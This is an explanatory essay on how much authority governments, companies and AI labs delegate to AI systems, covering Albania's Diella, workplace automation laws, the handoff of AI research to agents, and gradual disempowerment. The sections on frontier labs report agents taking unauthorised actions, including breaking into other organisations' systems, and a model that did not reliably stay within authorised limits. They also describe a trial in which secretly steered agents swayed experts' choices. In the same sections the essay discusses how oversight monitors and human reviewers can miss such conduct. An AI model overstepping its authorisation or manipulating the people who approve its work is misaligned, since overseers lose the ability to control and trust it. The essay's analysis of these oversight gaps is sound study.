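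The president's decree appointing the cabinet, however, did not list Diella among the ministers but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. When Rama had a video of Diella shown in parliament on 18 September, opposition members banged on their desks and the session ended after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme still passed, with votes from 82 of the 140 members, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

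Rama has also retreated from his first promise. He now says that the government is delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays a report from *El País*.

The system that would give Diella real work had not been built when Rama described it at a press conference in 2026. According to the Albanian Government, experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and construction could begin. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, help draft specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids. Anyone with a complaint could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

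If Albania builds this system as described, Diella will make decisions subject to a veto. The veto might work better here than in a shop or warehouse, because a company that loses a contract has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But it will work only as long as Albania keeps officials who can evaluate bids themselves.

Rama has argued that technology is fairer because it has no friends and Albania is "a nation of cousins". But the people who specify, buy and maintain the technology still have friends and relatives they could favor. Digi24 reports that anti-corruption prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. These accusations don't show that anybody tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why an impartial algorithm would not be enough if officials could corrupt the process of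 building it.

It will also be hard to tell how much Diella helps. The government reports that 23.5% of Albanian contracts attract only one bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%, but it reached that figure before the new system existed. It has also moved procurement from ministries to a central purchasing body, which takes decisions away from ministers without giving them to an AI.

A lawsuit makes Diella's position less secure than its title suggests. Anila Bisha, the actress who lent it her face and voice, is suing the government for €1 million because she agreed to let it use them for a website assistant, not a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue, according to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

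### The Emirates' cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates has given AI official roles in government, though not the title of minister. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The emirate of Abu Dhabi aims to run what it calls the world's first AI-native government by 2027.

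Neither federal announcement lets an AI enact a law, and federal laws still need the president's signature. But whoever drafts a law chooses most of its words, and ministers who receive drafts faster will have less time to read each one. The drafting office may therefore give AI more real authority than the advisory seat does. Cabinet discussions are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much ministers have relied on the system since January.

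| System | What it decides alone | Who can overrule it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Yu | Perhaps some routine approvals | NetDragon's management | The subsidiary's legal representative |
| Mika | No major decisions, according to Dictador | Dictador's executives | Dictador's executives |
| Aiden Insight | Nothing, since it has no vote | IHC's board | IHC's directors and executives |
| SKAI | Nothing, since it has one vote among several | The other directors and the government | The fund's human officers |
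| Diella | No known decisions on tenders | Rama, officials and the courts | Officials, with Rama responsible for the system |
| National AI System | Nothing, since it advises | The cabinet | The president, for federal laws |

### Companies without a human director

Company law is one reason these titles carry so little power. Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, and Fagan finds the same limit across the United States. British law allows one company to be a director of another, but at least one director must be human.

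These laws determine who can sit on the board but don't specify how closely directors must supervise the software. Fagan expects this supervision to decrease. He imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when tax law changes. Today the directors might need human specialists to check the updates. If the software became better than the specialists, the directors could perhaps fulfil their duties just by making sure it stayed better. Courts already let directors rely in good faith on their subordinates, and nobody expects an accountant to check a spreadsheet's sums by hand. The software would gain most of the real authority, although the board would keep its formal authority.

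This is harder than the comparison with a spreadsheet suggests. Everyone agrees on what a correct sum is, but tax specialists may disagree about what a new law means. A company needs some of those specialists to check whether its software is still better. Katja Langenbucher, another legal scholar, argues that boards can fulfil their duties only if they keep some discretion to overrule an AI.

Fagan also discusses a way to avoid a board, based on work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. In the United States, a person could set up a limited liability company, adopt an agreement that binds it to follow a program's instructions, and then resign as its only member. A model law for limited liability companies would dissolve one that had no members for 90 consecutive days, but Fagan thinks the founder might be able to exclude that limit in the agreement. He considers this the most promising legal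 route to a company without managers, though he suspects that existing law prohibits such companies in general.

Competition could make ownerless companies attractive. Suppose two automated services each charge $20 to file a tax return and spend $15 doing it. The owned service pays 21% tax on its $5 profit, or $1.05, and keeps $3.95. If the tax authorities can't trace the other service to an owner, it can avoid the tax, charge $18.95 and still keep $3.95. Fagan warns that untraceable services could drive out taxed ones this way. He proposes letting the first person who gains control of an ownerless AI keep it, and paying a bounty if capturing it would otherwise cost too much.

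But somebody who gives up a business also gives up its profits, so few people would have a reason to do it. The more likely case, which Fagan also considers, is an owner who uses anonymous payments to hide. That would be tax evasion by a person who still controls the AI. A program with no owner would be closer to an AI in charge of itself, but its power would be limited to one business.

### Three laws on automated decisions

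Besides company law, which reserves seats at the top of a firm for humans, three laws protect people affected by the firm's decisions. The oldest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and California's No Robo Bosses Act covers employees.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | No Robo Bosses Act |
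|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Applies since 25 May 2018 | EU countries must put it into national law by 2 December 2026 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects, if based solely on automated processing | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract, and equally harmful decisions | Discipline and dismissal |
| What a person must do | Intervene if the affected person asks, where a contract or consent permits the automated decision | Make the decision | Corroborate the decision, if the employer relied primarily on software |
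| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same ceiling | $500 per violation, apart from other remedies |

Article 22 is weaker than its reputation suggests. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, so a human can overturn the decision only after it has been made and somebody has asked.

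Besides requiring a person to make the decision, the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems. These people must have the training and authority to override the systems, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Platforms must also give workers written reasons for serious decisions and answer requests for review within two weeks. At least every two years, they must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers.

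Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 version of California's law, which also covered scheduling, because he thought it was too broad and duplicated existing rules, according to JD Supra's *Employer Guide to California’s New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026 (and Beyond)*. He signed the narrower version on 30 September 2026, according to the California Employment Law Report (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, described it as the first such law in the country.

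*SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", they must have a person corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that explains the software's role and names someone to contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used. The law covers public and private employers of any size (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026), but it exempts some defence and aviation work and lets unions waive its terms under certain conditions.

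Luna's shop in San Francisco will have to follow this law. If Luna recommends another dismissal for lateness after July 2027, and Andon Labs relies mainly on that recommendation, somebody will have to compare it with the shift records or other evidence and send the worker a notice. Luna could still cut a worker's hours without that review or notice, unless the cut was disciplinary. Amazon could also enforce its software's decisions about who works where without them. Most of the algorithmic management that employers report in surveys involves everyday instructions and monitoring, which the new law largely does not restrict.

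### What checking costs

The laws also change what an employer gains from full automation. Suppose that checking a dismissal takes a Californian manager two hours and costs $120. If the only penalty for skipping the check were a $500 fine, an employer would expect to save money by skipping it whenever it thought the chance of being caught was below 24%. But the employer risks more than the fine, because California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can sue, and a judge may award punitive damages and legal costs. Once they show that the employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or that it didn't rely mainly on the software. A careful employer will therefore want a record of who checked each dismissal and how.

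Workers have less power to start such cases than earlier drafts would have given them. Legislators removed workers' right to sue employers directly for breaking the law, and replaced access to 12 months of their own data with a description of it. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a June version that required a person to conduct an independent investigation. The final law requires only corroboration.

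The competitive pressure also differs from that on the two delivery companies. If every courier firm in California has to pay someone to check dismissals, none loses customers to a local rival because of the cost. A California software company may have competitors in Texas without this expense, but checking a few dismissals costs little compared with the company's wage bill.

### Whether the reviewer really looks

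A common objection is that the person required to decide will soon sign whatever the software recommends. European law partly addresses this. In 2018, EU data protection authorities issued guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. The score may therefore still count as an automated decision when a bank clerk signs the refusal.

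Courts have found violations of these laws. Several drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown, for instance, what qualifications the reviewers had. Judges can therefore recognize when human review is only a formality, but in this case it took an appeal and years of litigation.

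Fines don't always change a company's behaviour either. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it had not given its riders proper safeguards against automated decisions. In 2024 the authority fined it another €5 million after finding similar problems. These cases came from complaints and investigations, though, so they aren't evidence of how many employers comply.

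The Platform Work Directive and the California law are too new to show how well they work. The closest American evidence comes from New York City, which since 2023 has required employers to publish audits of some automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Californian employers can similarly avoid their state's law by how they interpret the word "primarily", although they will have to defend that interpretation if the state takes them to court.

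Evidence on human reviewers is mixed. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have agreed with the software, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that some clerks lacked time or feared trouble with their supervisors. The Platform Work Directive addresses that fear by protecting people who override software.

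A technical fault caused software at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show staff the wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

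California's law doesn't guarantee its reviewers this advantage. It lets them corroborate a dismissal using only the data that the software used. If a faulty clock recorded a punctual worker as late on 17 days, a manager could check the recommendation against the clock's records, find 17 late arrivals and approve the dismissal in good faith. To discover the mistake, she would have to ask the worker or a colleague, which the law permits but doesn't require.

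## How AI companies are delegating their own research

At the leading AI companies, agents now write most of the code, prepare training data, help test new models and monitor one another. If those agents have faults that nobody notices, they could pass them on to the models they help build. This risk doesn't arise with a faulty scheduling program, which can disrupt a shop's week but doesn't help design the next scheduling program.

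Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls the transfer of AI research to AI agents "Handoff". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides it into three parts: execution, review and decision-making. Execution means doing the research, such as writing code. Review means checking the agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour. Decision-making includes direction-setting, which means choosing questions and experiments, and authorisation, which means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a release. Handoff would be complete once agents developed their own successors without anybody directing, reviewing or approving the work.

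A few months earlier, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) used "Handoff" more narrowly, to mean that people hand over "significant decision-making power". Handoff in that sense had barely begun in November 2026, because people still made the largest decisions. But agents did much of the execution and review, so it was well under way by the newer definition.

### What it means for Claude to lead

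Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in carrying out research. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own model does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where people play no part. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

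Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Pistillo and colleagues quote these numbers correctly.

"Leads" overstates Claude's authority, because people still supervise the task, correct its course and approve the result. An engineer might ask Claude why a training run is slow and get back a diagnosis, a repair and some test results. Claude would have made dozens of small choices that she once made herself, but she could still reject the repair. On the scale of four degrees of delegation, the result needs human approval, while people can at most veto the choices along the way.

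Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work. The 26% figure is also an average for the whole company, so it could stay the same even if agents led every task in one line of research and improved models there with very little human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each kind of task separately. In November a Californian state agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels.

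The index is also a poor basis for forecasts so far. If the February figure was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 51% in February 2027, while the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of a new technology reaches 92%. Neither result would show that people had stopped approving the research, because Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while a person signed off on every piece.

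Counts of code are harder still to interpret. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and by November the share was above 90%. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). An eightfold rise in code doesn't imply an eightfold rise in research, because coding is only part of the job. But Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, each researcher's output had still more than doubled. Colleagues at METR disagreed. Kwa also noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

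OpenAI measures agents' working time instead. According to Pistillo and colleagues, in November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. But an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

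### Fifty transcripts a week

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint describes two layers of checks on them. An online monitor examines every action before the agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews transcripts of what agents have done. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

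Pistillo and colleagues inferred the total number of transcripts, which Anthropic didn't publish. The second system flags one or two in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply between 50 and 100 million transcripts. People would then read between one in a million and one in two million. Business Today gives the same rate of flags, and the arithmetic is right, but the estimate covers only that one platform. For OpenAI, the same report estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions went to further review.

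The other published figures allow a rough estimate of how much work the 50 transcripts record. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they put in about five million hours a week. Spread over 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is three to six minutes each, so 50 transcripts of average length would record two and a half to five hours of work. The most serious cases may well be longer, but people still see only a tiny fraction of what the agents do.

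Whether it matters that people read so few transcripts depends on how well the monitors choose which ones they see. If one transcript in a million records something seriously harmful, there would be 50 to 100 of these a week. A person who read 5,000 random transcripts a week would find one about every four years, while a perfect monitor could show her 50 every week. Reading a tiny share is therefore not a failure in itself, as airport staff also open very few bags and rely on a scanner for the rest.

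But outsiders don't know how good the selection is. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. They quote Anthropic's admission that it hadn't extensively evaluated its human review or the AI summaries that precede it, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. They propose planting flaws in the agents' work, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The United States already tests airport screeners in a similar way, by adding fake weapons to the images on their X-ray displays.

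Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but nobody has published one on the human reviewers. Apollo has a commercial interest in such testing, since it expects AI safety to become a large market and intends to help shape it (Apollo Research, 2026). A test of the reviewers would still be worth running, because without one a company could report that a person reviews the worst cases but not know how many of them that person misses.

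A company may also detect a problem without stopping it quickly. In 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their agents had done things nobody had authorised, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run.

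Pistillo and colleagues imagine a worse case, with 5,000 alerts at once. Reviewers now receive 50 transcripts a week. At that rate they would need almost two years to clear the alerts, though they could read more than 50 a week. In an emergency the company could also switch off the agents first and read the alerts later, but it would then be stopping tens of thousands of agents before it knew which of them, if any, were causing the trouble.

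### Who approves a new model

The Handoff report contradicts itself on decision-making. In the summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% figure that companies increasingly hand over high-level decisions to AI, including safety assessments and decisions to deploy a model. In the body, they call decision-making the least advanced of the three parts and write that people still set the broader direction, and that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the major decisions on whether to go ahead.

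The evidence supports the body of the report rather than its summary. The 26% figure covers tasks in which a person approves the result, so it isn't evidence that agents are approving releases. The report's main example of delegated direction comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a project in which agents made many small decisions and designed every experiment. But a person still made the largest decision by setting the project's direction, which was the only meaningful thing left for a person to do.

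Anthropic thinks this arrangement could be stable. The Decoder summarises three futures the company describes: progress stalls, AI systems improve themselves without people, or people keep control of direction and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic sees itself on the path to the third. Those 100 people would have formal authority over far more work than any of them could follow. They would gain power over everyone outside the company but also depend more on their AI agents.

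Approval could then become a formality, as Aghion and Tirole argued it can when superiors know less than their subordinates. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers on how agents influence experts' judgement about research. The experimenters secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence would require comparing that figure with how often people chose the same option without an agent's advice. Even so, the trial gives direct reason for caution about relying on human approval. A chief scientist who approves a training run may be choosing among proposals that agents wrote, using summaries that agents also wrote.

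The companies have said little about which approvals they will never delegate, so even if people make all the major decisions today, we can't assume they will next year. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it was considering requiring human review of "certain decisions", but didn't say which ones.

Pistillo and colleagues expect this stage to end quickly, and write that the companies expect complete Handoff between 2027 and 2028. Their sources are less definite. OpenAI's published goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people might still direct or approve its work. The other source is a May newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance that an AI would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%.

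### The cost of waiting for a person

The main commercial reason to delegate more is that people are slow. In an October article on employment at the company, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The table shows what this would mean for a 100-minute session.

| Change | Agent works | Agent waits | Whole session | Time saved |
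|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 100 minutes | None |
| The agent works twice as fast | 10 minutes | 80 minutes | 90 minutes | 10% |
| The agent finishes its work instantly | 0 minutes | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | 20% |
| The person takes half as long to reply | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 40% |
| The agent never waits | 20 minutes | 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 80% |

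This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process takes up a share w of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process takes 1 − w + w/s of the original time. The agent works for 20% of the session, so even an infinitely fast agent would save only that 20%, while halving the wait would save 40%.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step away from human involvement speeds up the work by more than the step before. This is true if each step removes the same amount of waiting. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, cutting the first 20 minutes of waiting makes the session 1.25 times as fast, and cutting the last 20 makes it twice as fast. But if each step only halves the remaining wait, the gains shrink from 1.67 times to 1.5 and then 1.33. Whether the gains grow depends on whether the last few human approvals are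 as easy to remove as the first. They are likely to be the hardest, because a company has more reason to keep a person in charge of a release than of a minor bug fix.

A single session is also a poor model of a research programme. A session left open while its user has lunch counts as waiting, although nobody may need the result until the afternoon. Staff can also run several sessions at once. Suppose an engineer runs five, each agent works for 20 minutes at a time, and each of her replies takes 20 minutes of careful reading. Each agent then waits 80 minutes for her reply, as in the table. Faster agents wouldn't speed anything up, because she is already busy the whole time. Spending ten minutes on each reply instead of 20 would make all five projects move twice as fast, so she is under pressure to read less carefully.

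The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. Catalini and colleagues' prediction about the cost of checking seems to have come true there, in a company that can afford excellent checkers.

Other delays, such as waiting for training runs, don't depend on staff. In a hypothetical 100-day project, agents might work for 20 days, wait for staff for 20, and wait for training runs on a fixed number of chips for 60. Halving the wait for staff would save 10 days. The company would gain more from buying chips than from dismissing its reviewers.

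### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much research has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit, studied internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

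METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If both estimates are right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

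The estimate relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

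Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported a far larger speedup. In informal polls, they said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave this estimate little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. Both numbers could be right under Amdahl's law, since making 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would make the whole process about twice as fast.

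Estimates differ on how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic earlier estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as a gain of roughly 40 times, considers that far too high, and guesses that five times would be enough. METR's findings are closer to Redwood's guess, at least in that nobody at Anthropic seems to have become 40 times as fast.

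Staff told METR in interviews that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So Anthropic may have doubled its pace while people kept the major decisions, which weakens the claim that a company has to hand those decisions to AI to compete. But once a company has automated most of its other research work, those decisions will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

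Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the assessment harder to check, but argued that the details would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His reason is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but that this check was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic's own figure, 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July, therefore has no outside confirmation.

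Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar problem. The company's safety policy sets the threshold at dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and the company itself decides whether it has crossed it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked to her as if the threshold had been crossed, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told investors that it might meet its definition soon.

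### Racing and pausing

Surveys of ordinary employers never asked whether a firm would have delegated if its rivals had not. Anthropic has come close to answering that question about itself. It once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that would stop if it were comfortably ahead, but continues because it is not, is by its own account responding to competition. Anthropic might also be using its rivals as an excuse to do what it already wanted to do, but it did write the condition into its policy.

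The companies also see an unusually large benefit in being first. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's view that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". If Anthropic is right, a developer that falls behind may never catch up, whereas a delivery company that automates late may win back any customers it loses. The AI developer therefore has more reason to remove a slow human check.

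OpenAI's target of building an automated researcher by March 2028 is weaker evidence that competition is driving AI companies to delegate research. The company says it is making strong progress towards the target, so it clearly intends to delegate much more. But an AI laboratory with no competitors might choose the same goal, out of scientific ambition or to save money.

However, the companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering the training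 of its most capable models and their use of tools. Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

These pauses were expensive, which suggests that competition does not always override caution. But they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies and drawn the attention of investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down when they suffered the consequences of a mistake, much as the insurer checks its AI's decisions when it has to pay for the errors. They might not do the same for a risk that would fall mainly on other people, or that had not yet produced an incident.

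A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so shelving a release restrains delegation less than it seems to. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models. OpenAI's September pause restrained delegation more directly. Agents can't run experiments without tools, so the company was taking back work it had given to its most capable models.

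Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, did not. Pistillo and colleagues cite a July open statement on the same subject, signed by 1,386 people at the leading companies.

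Anthropic did not slow down on its own. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, completed another internal training run in September or October, and released two more models in November. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Continuing was not necessarily hypocritical, because Amodei had asked for coordination, and his company had argued since June that a pause by one developer would only change who was in the lead. In the same way, the managers of North and South could each sincerely campaign for a rule against delegation and keep delegating until the city passed one. The only step Anthropic committed to alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

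When Anthropic published its measurements in September, it noted that it would expect the numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down. By late November they had not agreed to do so. METR had seen no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that finding.

OpenAI's broad pause remains the best evidence that a leading developer can still take work back from its agents. If a company stopped all its agents tomorrow, it would still have researchers who remember how to work without them. Taking work back will become harder as agents do more of it. OpenAI's research already uses 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday, so agents supply about 85% of the working time, although probably a much smaller share of the value.

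## Whether many delegated decisions add up to one AI in charge

OpenAI can still take work back from its agents because it employs people who know how to do that work. It also has to listen to those people, since it would struggle if they left. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures similarly serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. If AI replaced people in most roles, that reason would disappear, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

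This is the most developed argument that many separate acts of delegation could leave people without control, though it doesn't extend to one AI ending up with the control they lost.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues write that people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without anybody intending it. For example, a person can buy coffee almost anywhere in a rich country because she earns money by working, and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money too. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70% of output. The economy therefore consists mostly of people producing things for other people.

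If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give people most of their spending money, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Early wage growth could be misleading. In a simple simulation in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. Employers also have reasons besides speed to switch to AI, since they pay taxes on human staff and must follow rules on wages and safety, while few such costs apply to AI.

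The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment, and a made-up example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, but the economy then grows by 10% a year while their income grows by 3%. After 25 years they are twice as rich, but their share of all income has fallen to 19%. Many of them might not mind. But if rents rise as fast as the whole economy, because data centres compete with houses for land, a household that used to spend a third of its income on rent would need about 170% of its income to rent the same home.

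Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, who can refuse an order or let a revolt succeed. Anthropic's idea that a dictator needs "many hands" is based on the same observation. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and policed its streets with machines, would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

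Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in a model from Meta. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because language models could easily imitate it.

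### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution for protection from another only moves the problem. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Citizens would then need the government's payments to live, while the government would no longer need their taxes. This would give it economic power over them and less reason to listen to them.

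Institutions can also corrupt one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence the law and public opinion. An AI company whose profits depended on replacing workers could do the same, and each success would give it more money for the next attempt. None of this requires a conspiracy, since people can have ordinary reasons for each decision. A minister buys software to shorten a queue and a lonely person talks to a chatbot, and both may be better off.

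Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in people permanently losing influence over the world, and perhaps in extinction. They call the risk substantial but give no probability. The weakest step in their argument is that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. This is partly because workers expect to become pensioners themselves, a reason that would disappear if nobody worked, but also because pensioners vote.

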